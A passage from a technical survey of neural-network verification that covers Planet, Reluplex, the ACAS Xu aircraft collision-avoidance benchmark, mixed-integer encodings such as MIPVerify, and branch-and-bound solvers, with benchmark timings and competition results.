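### Predicting vehicle collisions

Ehlers's first benchmark was a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle turns. The network has a layer of 40 linear neurons, a max-pooling layer, 19 ReLUs and two outputs. For each of 100 examples, Ehlers searched for the largest ε, up to 0.05, such that changing every input by at most ε never changed the prediction. Each search repeatedly halved the range of possible values of ε until it was narrower than 0.002, and the searches took 500 queries in total.

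Ehlers compared Planet with Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices, with a limit of one hour per query. Both were too slow to be practical when given only the network and the query. When Ehlers added the linear constraints that Planet had computed, Yices was much faster but still slower than Planet, while Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most queries, even counting the time to compute the constraints.

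The constraints follow from the original problem, so they remove no counterexamples and only help a solver discard impossible branches sooner. Gurobi's large improvement suggests that good bounds mattered at least as much as Planet's specialized logical search. But the test used only one small network. Planet also spent most of its time in GLPK, which is less optimized than Gurobi, and Yices was at a disadvantage because it used exact arithmetic.

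The queries were also fairly easy. When Bunel and colleagues ran them again, most solvers, including Planet and Reluplex, solved all 500 in about ten seconds or less per query. Gurobi without Planet's bounds still failed on some, but by returning false counterexamples. Ehlers's search method places some queries very close to the point where the prediction changes, so small numerical errors can lead to a wrong answer. Planet has little protection against such errors, because it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic with a safety margin of 0.0001 in some comparisons. Even so, Ehlers found no disagreements between Planet and Yices.

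### Recognizing handwritten digits

Ehlers also tested Planet on MNIST digits, using a simplified version of the convolutional network LeNet. Ehlers counts 1,341 nodes, but most are pixels or linear neurons. Only 48 max-pooling neurons, with 16 inputs each, and 18 ReLUs require a choice, which allows 16⁴⁸ × 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰ combinations (the paper gives 2¹⁶² by mistake). The network classified 95.05% of the test images correctly.

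The goal of some queries was to find any image for which the network scores 2 higher than every other digit by a given margin. The goal of others was to determine whether noise could make the network classify a particular image of a 3 as a 4 without changing pixels near the edge of the image.

| Query | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 2 leads by 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| Score for 2 leads by 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
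| Score for 2 leads by 35 | no answer | 4 h limit |
| Score for 2 leads by 50 | proved impossible | 4 min 41 s |
| 3 becomes 4, each pixel changes by up to 8% | proved impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| 3 becomes 4, each pixel changes by up to 12% | no answer | 4 h limit |
| 3 becomes 4, noise differs by up to 5% between neighbouring pixels | proved impossible | 9 min 2 s |

Planet quickly ruled out a lead of 50 but could not determine whether a lead of 35 was possible, which is closer to the largest lead the network can produce. Gurobi did not find an image with a lead of 35 in four hours either, even with Planet's constraints. Small changes to a query could therefore determine whether it took minutes or produced no answer. In the unfinished query with 12% noise, Planet learned long conflict clauses, which each exclude relatively few combinations.

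The noise results cover only one image and one wrong digit, so we can infer little from them about the network's robustness in general. But they show that Planet can work with more realistic kinds of noise. The last query allows large changes to many pixels as long as the noise varies smoothly, as a stain on scanned paper might.

Ehlers identified two main weaknesses in Planet. It had no specialized method for choosing which neuron to split on, and its linear programs took too long to solve for larger networks. In the original LeNet, computing a lower bound for a single neuron took more than 30 minutes. At that rate, computing both bounds for a thousand neurons before starting the search would take about six weeks.

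## Why did the ACAS Xu aircraft networks become the first shared benchmark?

Planet and Reluplex appeared in the same year with different test problems. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues used for Reluplex became standard, and verification researchers still use them nine years later. The networks come from work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

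ACAS Xu belongs to the next generation of the warning system that large commercial aircraft must carry today. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes how its designers built the part that advises turns. They modelled an encounter with another aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty, then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes, to score every manoeuvre in every situation. The resulting lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Leaving out entries where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still held five scores for each of 120 million situations and took up more than 2 GB, which was too much for existing aircraft electronics.

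Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each of the five scores is for one possible advisory. One advisory is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The others are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

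Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced the memory required by a factor of 1,000. In many situations the two best advisories have almost the same score, so a small error can swap them. A network trained to minimize ordinary squared error gave the same turning advisories as the table only 72–74% of the time. The researchers therefore increased the penalty for errors that make the best advisory look worse or another one look better, which raised agreement to 90–94%. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, this network performed slightly better than the table. Even so, they acknowledged "significant certification concerns" about using a neural network.

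The single network took longer to run than a table lookup. Researchers then replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs and has five outputs and six hidden layers, with 300 ReLUs in total. Together they have about as many parameters as the single network and need less than 3 MB, but each decision uses only one network. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), splitting the table this way made the networks as fast as the original lookups.

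Replacing the table with a network made the system harder to certify. The table has a finite number of entries, and the system uses the nearest entry for any input between them, so a program could in principle check every entry. A network computes new scores for every input, so it may give a dangerous advisory somewhere between the encounters engineers simulate, however many they run.

### Ten requirements for safe advice

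Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Each one limits the inputs to certain ranges and states a condition on the advisories' scores. The lowest score marks the best advisory, so "never clear of conflict" means that some other advisory always scores lower.

| No. | Requirement | Networks | Reluplex's result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 h (proofs only) |
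| 2 | Same situations: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 h |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 h |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 h |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 h |
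| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 h |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 h |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 h |

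An engineer can recognize most of these properties as safety requirements without knowing anything about neural networks. In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 metres) away, within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. Both aircraft are so fast that they would meet in less than a second, so a system that reported "clear of conflict" would be plainly defective. Katz and colleagues left out three networks for cases where "clear of conflict" can be the right answer, because the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for at least another minute.

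Properties 5 and 9 require a strong turn in a particular direction, and property 9 requires it even though the previous advisory was a weak turn the other way. Properties 6, 7 and 10 forbid needless turns. This matters because the designers of ACAS Xu also wanted to minimize disruptive alerts.

The properties are necessary for safety but not sufficient, because they concern the advisory at a single moment, while avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with existing work on finding situations from which the table's advice cannot lead to a collision.

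### What Reluplex found

Property 1 took the most work. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days (394,517 seconds), an average of 2.7 hours per network, and made 1.5 million case splits. It timed out on the other four. Properties 3 and 4 cover much narrower ranges of inputs and took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively. Reluplex also timed out on Property 7, which covers every distance, angle and speed that the network accepts. In all, the queries that Reluplex settled took about ten days of computing.

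The 35 counterexamples to property 2 revealed a problem with the requirement. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so if the aircraft was already turning, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable.

Reluplex's counterexample to property 8 confirmed a real fault in the network. After a "weak left" advisory, when the intruder was far above or below, the network could recommend something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict", which disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

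Katz and colleagues also tested one network's robustness at five arbitrary inputs. For each input, they checked whether the best advisory stays the same throughout an ℓ∞ ball, using five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Three inputs were robust at every radius. At the other two, Reluplex found a different advisory within 0.05 but proved there was none within 0.025.

Proof time rose steeply with the radius. For the slowest input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. A larger ball usually leaves more ReLUs unstable, so the solver has more cases to consider.

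A stronger property, global robustness, requires that any two inputs within a certain distance of each other produce similar scores. Katz and colleagues checked it by joining two copies of the network in one query and letting the inputs range over the whole domain. The second copy doubled the number of ReLUs, and they managed the check only for small networks.

### Why other researchers used the set

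Much of the ACAS Xu networks' appeal was practical. Katz and colleagues published their program and experiments online, so other groups could run the same queries and compare their times with the published ones, without having to train networks or invent properties. Using existing problems also gave readers less reason to suspect these groups of choosing ones that suited their own solvers.

The problems also varied usefully in difficulty. Reluplex solved some in minutes, took days on others, and timed out on five. Researchers could show progress with a new tool by solving the easy queries faster or by solving those that had timed out. Several later papers presented their tools as improvements by showing that they outperformed Reluplex on these networks.

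The application also mattered, because a proof about a collision-avoidance system is easier to justify to engineers and regulators than a proof that altering a few pixels cannot make a network classify a 3 as a 4. Pilots and aircraft designers can say what the right advisory is in a wide range of situations, whereas it is hard to write down any requirement for an image classifier beyond robustness around particular images.

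### What the benchmark favours

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region instead of splitting on ReLUs. Cutting each input range into ten parts produces 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check quickly with simple bounds. Within each box, more ReLUs are stable and the bounds are tighter, as in the two-neuron example, where interval arithmetic became exact on a smaller square. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even cutting each pixel's range in half would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

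A method can therefore do very well on ACAS Xu but be useless for images. Some current tools switch methods for this reason. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can for example split the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

The networks are also small, with about 13,000 parameters each, and they resemble one another because they have the same layout and imitate parts of the same table. Results on all 45 are therefore weaker evidence that a verification method generalizes than results on 45 unrelated networks would be. Counts of solved queries are also skewed toward properties 1 to 4, which the current version of the benchmark checks on every network. These four account for 180 of its 186 queries, while the six more varied properties account for one each.

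The wide input regions also leave many ReLUs unstable, so a verifier that never splits often fails. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition, searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties in the ACAS Xu set (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The benchmark has thus tended to favor complete solvers, and it gave researchers little reason to accept an answer of "unknown".

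### The benchmark today

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, still includes the original ACAS Xu networks and properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists CORA and nnenum among the tools that entered the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2025. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query: PyRAT; α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound; and Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool.

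PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in less than 3 seconds each, excluding startup time. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours, Vibecheck 8.4 seconds and PyRAT 10.3 seconds. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 8 in 0.32 seconds, compared with 11 hours for Reluplex. Some of the difference comes from hardware, since all three newer tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

The new results also complete and correct the old ones. Ladner and colleagues number the queries without naming them, but the answers are consistent with the queries following the order of the properties. For example, in the positions where properties 3 and 4 would fall, the only counterexamples are for the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out.

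Reluplex timed out on property 7, but α,β-CROWN later showed that the property is false by finding a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. The network can advise a strong turn even when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds.

They also show that property 2 holds for two of the 36 networks that Reluplex checked, not one. Either one of Reluplex's 35 counterexamples was false, perhaps because of rounding, or the published count is wrong. Katz and colleagues did not check the nine networks whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict", and property 2 fails on five of them. A tendency to repeat the previous advisory cannot explain these failures, because it would improve the score for "clear of conflict".

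Several tools now solve every original query, so the set can no longer distinguish the best ones. Researchers have started to build harder problems from the same networks. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, rewrites networks from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, to make stable ReLUs unstable without changing the function each network computes.

The competition also added two sets of 50 queries on ACAS Xu networks, called "isomorphic" and "monotonic". Both sets use a new file format that can express properties of several networks, or of several runs of one network. These properties resemble global robustness, which Reluplex could check only on small networks. Four tools solved all the monotonic queries, every one of which has a counterexample. Only α,β-CROWN solved all the isomorphic queries; PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38.

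## What did mixed-integer programming gain over the SMT-style solvers?

Gurobi solved only three of eight queries in the Reluplex comparison, but it kept up with Planet in Ehlers's tests once Ehlers had added Planet's linear constraints. During 2017, at least five research groups wrote ReLU networks as mixed-integer programs (MIPs) and ran commercial solvers on them. These solvers build on decades of work on search and linear programming that the developers of a new SMT-style solver would have to repeat. They also minimize directly, so a single run can find the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest change to an input that changes the network's classification. Reluplex can only narrow this number down through a series of yes-or-no queries.

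### One 0/1 variable for each ReLU

Take an unstable ReLU with input x, output y and input bounds l < 0 < u. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ x
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

This is essentially the encoding from the Reluplex comparison, with the neuron's bounds in place of the huge constant M. It describes the ReLU exactly, because a = 0 allows only y = 0 with x ≤ 0, and a = 1 allows only y = x with x ≥ 0. A stable ReLU does not need the variable a.

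A MIP solver first lets every a take any value from 0 to 1. The result is a linear program in which each ReLU has the same triangle as in Planet, because y is highest when its two upper limits are equal. If the solution has a fractional value for some a, the solver branches by fixing that a to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, then solves a linear program for each. It discards a branch if the linear program has no solution or if its bound already proves the property. This procedure is called branch and bound, and each linear program in the search is a *node*.

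How many branches the solver can discard depends on the bounds l and u. Suppose the true range of x is [−1, 9]. At x = 0, the upper limits on y are 9a and 1 − a, which meet at a = 0.1, so the relaxed output can reach 0.9. If the encoding uses ±9 as the bounds instead, the limits become 9a and 9(1 − a), which meet at a = ½, and the output can reach 4.5. At x = −1, the true bounds allow only the correct output, 0, while the ±9 bounds allow outputs up to 4. Both encodings are exact when a must be a whole number, so they differ only in the relaxation, which the solver relies on for every branch it discards.

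### The first encodings

Most early encodings used symmetric bounds, with one large constant M in place of both −l and u. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (May 2017), Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess computed M for each neuron with interval arithmetic. On small MNIST networks, this was not reliably faster than setting M to 10,000 everywhere. One query's time fell from 478 to 187 seconds, but another's rose from 517 to 764. They gained more by solving a small MIP over the two preceding layers for each neuron and having the solver branch on early layers first. This version solved five queries that had timed out after an hour with both other methods, four of them in about two minutes or less. The extra work slowed down easy queries, one of which went from 0.3 to 18.7 seconds.

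Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used a "sufficiently large" M and paid more attention to rounding errors. They allowed tiny violations of each layer's constraints, had Gurobi minimize the total violation, and accepted a solution only if this total was very small. One of their networks balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Gurobi proved that the network strongly favors pushing right for a range of states where the pole leans right. They reported that their method could handle more than 500 ReLUs, and remarked that Katz and colleagues mention no attempt to optimize the Gurobi runs in the Reluplex comparison.

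*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presents Sherlock, a tool that uses the MIP solver as rarely as possible. To find a network's maximum output, Sherlock starts from a sample input and raises the output by solving linear programs, each limited to inputs that share the same ReLU states. When this stops working, it uses the MIP solver, Gurobi, to check whether any input gives an output at least 0.001 higher. If one does, the search resumes from that input. Otherwise, Sherlock has proved the maximum to within 0.001.

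Sherlock took just under ten minutes to find a range for a network with two inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons, while Reluplex found none within an hour. Reluplex was at a disadvantage because it cannot optimize, so Dutta and colleagues had to query it repeatedly with smaller and smaller intervals. However, Sherlock solved none of 100 random networks with ten inputs, 250 hidden neurons and half of the possible connections present, given 20 minutes for each.

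Fischetti and Jo (2017) gave the clearest early evidence that bounds matter, in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*. They wrote each ReLU's input as p − s, where p and s cannot be negative and a 0/1 variable forces one of them to be zero. Since p is the ReLU's output and s is the size of a negative input, the upper limits on p and s correspond to u and −l. Solvers can derive such limits by passing the input ranges through the network, which may be why Cheng and colleagues gained so little from interval arithmetic. But Fischetti and Jo found that these limits can be "rather inaccurate". They instead went through the network layer by layer and solved two MIPs for each neuron, maximizing p in one and s in the other, and left out all later layers.

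They then used the solver CPLEX to look for the smallest total change in pixel values that would make the network classify a digit as a particular wrong one, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. With the same solver and images, the tighter bounds raised the share of images solved from 24% to 98% for a network with 54 hidden ReLUs, and from 7% to 67% for one with 70. The solving times exclude computing the bounds, but Fischetti and Jo had to do that only once per network, because the bounds hold for every possible image. The networks were tiny, however, and two slightly larger ones, with 104 and 186 hidden ReLUs, took an hour or more.

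### MIPVerify

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake took exact verification to much larger networks in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, which first appeared in November 2017 and was published at a conference in 2019. Their program, MIPVerify, writes a robustness query as a mixed-integer program and solves it with Gurobi. It uses asymmetric bounds, as Fischetti and Jo did, but computes them differently.

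One difference is that MIPVerify's bounds have to hold only for valid images in the ℓ∞ ball around the image under test, instead of for all images. In such a small region, most ReLUs are stable. But the program has to compute new bounds for each image, so it's important to compute them quickly.

MIPVerify bounds the input to each ReLU by *progressive bound tightening*. It first applies interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose. If this shows that a ReLU is stable, the program stops there, because a tighter bound would not change the encoding. It solves linear programs only for the remaining neurons, using the triangle relaxation for all earlier ReLUs. The first hidden layer never requires linear programs, because the pixels vary independently and so interval arithmetic is exact.

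MIPVerify applies the same idea to the output. An image is robust if the correct label's score stays at least as high as the highest of the other scores. Encoding that highest score takes one 0/1 variable for each label that could attain it, so MIPVerify drops any label whose highest possible score is below another's lowest.

### Which improvement mattered most?

The earlier MIP verifiers had no public code, so Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of removing each improvement from their own program. The test was to find the adversarial error of an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. Adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change of at most ε per pixel. The times are means per image.

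| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MIP | Total | Mean nodes | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All improvements | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0 |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0 |
| No restricted region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| No asymmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, the program computed every bound with linear programs and took about twice as long. Without the restricted region, the total rose to 58 seconds, not counting a one-time 3,593 seconds to compute bounds it could reuse for every image. Almost all of the increase was in the search, which took about 700 times as long.

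Removing asymmetric bounds had by far the largest effect, but 97% of the total 4,598 seconds went into computing bounds. The paper doesn't explain why, but the symmetric encoding probably loosens the relaxation of each layer, which loosens the bounds of the next layer and leaves many more neurons for the linear programs. The final search also took over 1,600 times as long as it did with all the improvements.

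Tjeng and colleagues concluded that MIPVerify should be several orders of magnitude faster than the three verifiers with symmetric bounds, and at least ten times as fast as Fischetti and Jo's method. This is an estimate, because they could not run the other programs and instead used modified versions of MIPVerify that only roughly reproduce them. For instance, the modified versions have no equivalent of Cheng and colleagues' bounds across two layers. The network was also unusually easy to verify, because its developers had used certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

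With all its improvements, MIPVerify settled more than 95% of the images without branching. Although it was a complete verifier, its bounds on this network were usually tight enough that it didn't need to search.

### Exact answers for image classifiers

MIPVerify computed this network's adversarial error as exactly 4.38%, the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. Earlier methods had only placed it between 4.11% and 5.82%. The lower bound came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradients towards a misclassification, and the upper bound came from an incomplete verifier. MIPVerify took about ten hours on eight processor cores to process the entire test set.

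The gap was much wider for a network with the same layout that was trained to be robust up to ε = 0.4. The adversarial examples PGD found showed that its error was at least 39.22%, and the incomplete verifier proved that it was at most 62.49%. The true error was 48.98%, so the attack made the network look considerably more robust than it was.

The exact results also showed how much incomplete verifiers could underestimate a network's robustness. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, their best lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, measured by the largest change to any pixel, was less than half the true value. Tjeng and colleagues report finding the true value two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, although they took Reluplex's times from another group's paper.

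The largest network verified with MIPVerify had 107,496 ReLUs and classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, MIPVerify ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images and bounded the adversarial error between 77.29% and 77.60%. This result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because the network misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered images, leaving only about a quarter to check for adversarial changes.

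### Why size was a poor guide to difficulty

Tjeng and colleagues found that solving time correlated more closely with the number of unstable ReLUs than with the total number of ReLUs. The MNIST networks in this table were tested at ε = 0.1, and the counts and times are averages per image.

| Network | Training | Unstable ReLUs | All ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200, MNIST | adversarial | 55 | 400 | 3.7 s |
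| Small convolutional, MNIST | certified, linear programs | 121 | 4,804 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | adversarial | 546 | 4,804 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, MNIST | certified, linear programs | 312 | 48,064 | 46 s |
| One layer of 500, MNIST | certified, semidefinite | 298 | 500 | 312 s |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | certified, linear programs | 1,906 | 107,496 | 15 s |

The two small convolutional networks have identical layouts, but the one trained on adversarial examples had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took 39 times as long to verify. MIPVerify could only bound its error between 4.21% and 7.21%. Adversarial training does not always make a network this hard to verify, since another network trained this way, with two layers of 200 units, took under four seconds.

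The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain the running times either. The CIFAR-10 network had by far the most but took only 15 seconds. MIPVerify's bounds ruled out about seven labels per image for that network and none for the slowest network, which had a single layer of 500 units.

This slowest network came from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who had trained it to suit their own incomplete verifier. That verifier uses semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimization than linear programming. Although MIPVerify is complete, it ran out of time on 16% of the images, including 372 that the semidefinite verifier could certify. It still proved a tighter upper bound on adversarial error, 30.81% compared with 34.77%. Combining the two sets of proofs lowers the bound to 27.09%.

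Many of this network's weights were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the hidden-layer weights and the smallest 25% of the output-layer weights to zero and rescaled the rest, which cut the mean verification time from 312 to 70 seconds. This produced a different network, but its test error was only slightly higher, at 4.22% instead of 4.18%.

### Why Gurobi failed on one set of problems and succeeded on another

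The encoding Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi was correct, but its huge M made the relaxation very loose. Gurobi could tighten M by passing the input ranges through the network, but this probably helped little, because interval bounds tend to become very loose over the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network.

A huge M also causes numerical errors. By default, Gurobi treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If M is a million, a = 0.00001 counts as zero but still allows an inactive ReLU to output 10.

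The problems differed as well as the encodings. MIPVerify's queries covered small balls around single images, where few ReLUs were unstable, and most of the networks had been trained for robustness. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of inputs. The success on images therefore does not prove that a better encoding alone would have let Gurobi succeed in the Reluplex comparison. The best evidence that encodings matter comes from the tests of Ehlers and of Fischetti and Jo, who each changed only the constraints and kept the solver and queries the same.

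The choice of solver made a smaller difference. On the network with 4.38% error, MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 19 with the free solver Cbc, and 36 with GLPK, the solver Planet uses. With GLPK, it timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Tighter than the triangle

The triangle is the tightest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU whose input is a single number. But that input is a weighted sum of several values, and the triangle depends only on the sum. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues showed in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) that an encoding can be tighter if it also uses the individual values.

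Their example is a neuron that computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The sum inside the ReLU lies between −1.5 and 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows up to 0.25. This point is a corner of the input square, so it cannot be an average of other inputs. The tightest convex relaxation therefore allows only 0 there.

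The usual encoding gives y two upper limits, which here are y ≤ 0.5a and y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5a. Anderson and colleagues add limits that treat some inputs as variables and replace the others with their extreme values. Keeping x₂ and replacing x₁ with 1 gives

y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a.

Adding this to y ≤ 0.5a gives 2y ≤ x₂, so y must be 0 whenever x₂ is 0, which rules out the false output of 0.25.

The error of the usual encoding can be much larger when a neuron has more inputs. Take a neuron that adds up 100 inputs between −1 and 1. If half of the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the sum is 0 and so is the neuron's true output, but the encoding's relaxation allows an output of 50.

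There is one limit for each subset of the inputs, so a neuron with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰. Given a solution of the relaxation, the solver can find the most violated limit without listing them all. It chooses, for each input separately, whichever of the two treatments gives the smaller value, which takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The solver then adds that limit to the linear program and solves again. In the full version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues call the resulting encoding *ideal*, which means that the 0/1 variable is a whole number at every corner of the relaxed region. The guarantee covers one neuron at a time, so a relaxation of the entire network can still be loose.

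Another known encoding is equally tight but copies the inputs for every neuron. Anderson and colleagues compared all of these on 100 queries for a small, ordinarily trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Gurobi averaged 174 seconds with the new limits, compared with 890 for the encoding that copies inputs and 1,233 for the usual one. The usual encoding reached the 30-minute time limit on 79 of the 100 queries.

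On a larger network, the experiment measured only the bound Gurobi computed before branching. This bound caps how far a wrong label's score can exceed the correct one's, so it must fall below zero to prove robustness. The plain relaxation gave 302 in 3 seconds, and the new limits gave 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own general-purpose methods reached 247 but took over ten minutes. With the encoding that copies inputs, Gurobi could not solve even the first linear program within half an hour.

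None of these bounds came close to zero, although ε was only about 0.04. The network had nearly the same layout as the small convolutional one that MIPVerify verified at ε = 0.1 in 3.5 seconds per image. MIPVerify's more careful bounds may explain part of the difference, but its network, unlike Anderson and colleagues', had also been through certified training.

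## How was Reluplex overtaken on the ACAS Xu benchmark?

Reluplex lost its lead on ACAS Xu in 2018 to solvers that recomputed bounds after every split. Most of them split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Better encodings alone did not let commercial optimizers overtake Reluplex. When Bunel and colleagues gave Gurobi a mixed-integer encoding with bounds from Planet's triangle relaxation, it still solved fewer ACAS Xu queries in two hours than Reluplex did.

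### Exact solvers as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues first released their work in November 2017, published it at a conference in 2018 and extended it in 2020. They showed that Reluplex and Planet, which their developers had presented as SMT-style solvers, are both forms of branch and bound.

In this view, both work like a MIP solver. They keep splitting the query and discard every part where the lower bound on the output is above zero. The solver also tests individual inputs and stops as soon as one gives a negative output, because that input is a counterexample.

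Three choices define such a solver: what to split, in what order, and how to compute the bounds. Reluplex splits ReLUs, choosing which ones by how often it has repaired them. Its relaxation only requires an unstable ReLU's output to be at least zero, at least the input, and at most the upper bound u. Planet also splits ReLUs and uses the tighter triangle relaxation, but it has no method for deciding which ReLU to split first. Reluplex's repairs also fit this scheme, as a way of looking for an input with a negative output.

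This allowed Bunel and colleagues to change one choice at a time. They built three solvers:

- *reluBaB* splits the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one.
- *BaB* cuts the widest input range in half.
- *BaBSB* also halves an input range, but first estimates which cut would help most.

To make this estimate, BaBSB tries halving each input range in turn and computes a quick lower bound for each half. It then picks the input whose worse half has the highest bound. The quick bound comes from Wong and Kolter's work on training robust networks and takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. With five inputs, BaBSB needs only ten such bounds to choose a cut.

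All three solvers choose the subproblem with the lowest bound next. After each split, they rebuild the triangle relaxation layer by layer, solving linear programs to find new lower and upper bounds for the hidden neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so one subproblem can take up to 600 linear programs.

### Fewer and more expensive nodes

Bunel and colleagues ran the solvers on 188 ACAS Xu queries, with one processor core and two hours per query. Reluplex solved 149 (79.26%), more than any other existing method they tested. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour, and matched Reluplex's success rate with about a hundredth of its time limit.

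They examined 20 of the queries more closely to find out where the speed came from. The table gives each solver's mean time per node, where a node is one subproblem.

| Solver | What it splits | Relaxation after a split | Time per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | ReLUs | original triangles | 0.0015 s |
| Gurobi with Planet's bounds | 0/1 variables | Gurobi's own methods | 0.017 s |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | looser than the triangle | 0.30 s |
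| reluBaB | ReLUs | rebuilt triangles | 1.69 s |
| BaB | widest input range | rebuilt triangles | 2.11 s |
| BaBSB | input range chosen by quick bounds | rebuilt triangles | 1.81 s |

Rebuilding the relaxation made each node take over a thousand times as much computation as in Planet. This was still worthwhile because a search tree can double in size with every level of splits, so tighter bounds that let the solver stop ten levels earlier can make the tree about a thousand times smaller.

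The comparison between reluBaB and Planet comes closest to isolating this effect. Both split ReLUs and use triangle relaxations, but reluBaB solved many more queries. Choosing better splits also helped. BaBSB, which differs from BaB only in how it chooses splits, visited about a tenth as many nodes. Splitting inputs rather than ReLUs made little difference in itself, since BaB did only slightly better than reluBaB.

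The hundredfold speedup over Reluplex is less certain than these internal comparisons. Reluplex and Planet used the free solver GLPK for their linear programs, while the new solvers used Gurobi, and Bunel and colleagues warn readers to take this into account. This could matter a lot, because MIPVerify ran about ten times slower with GLPK than with Gurobi. But the new solvers were written in Python and the old ones in C++, which is usually much faster.

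### Dividing the input region

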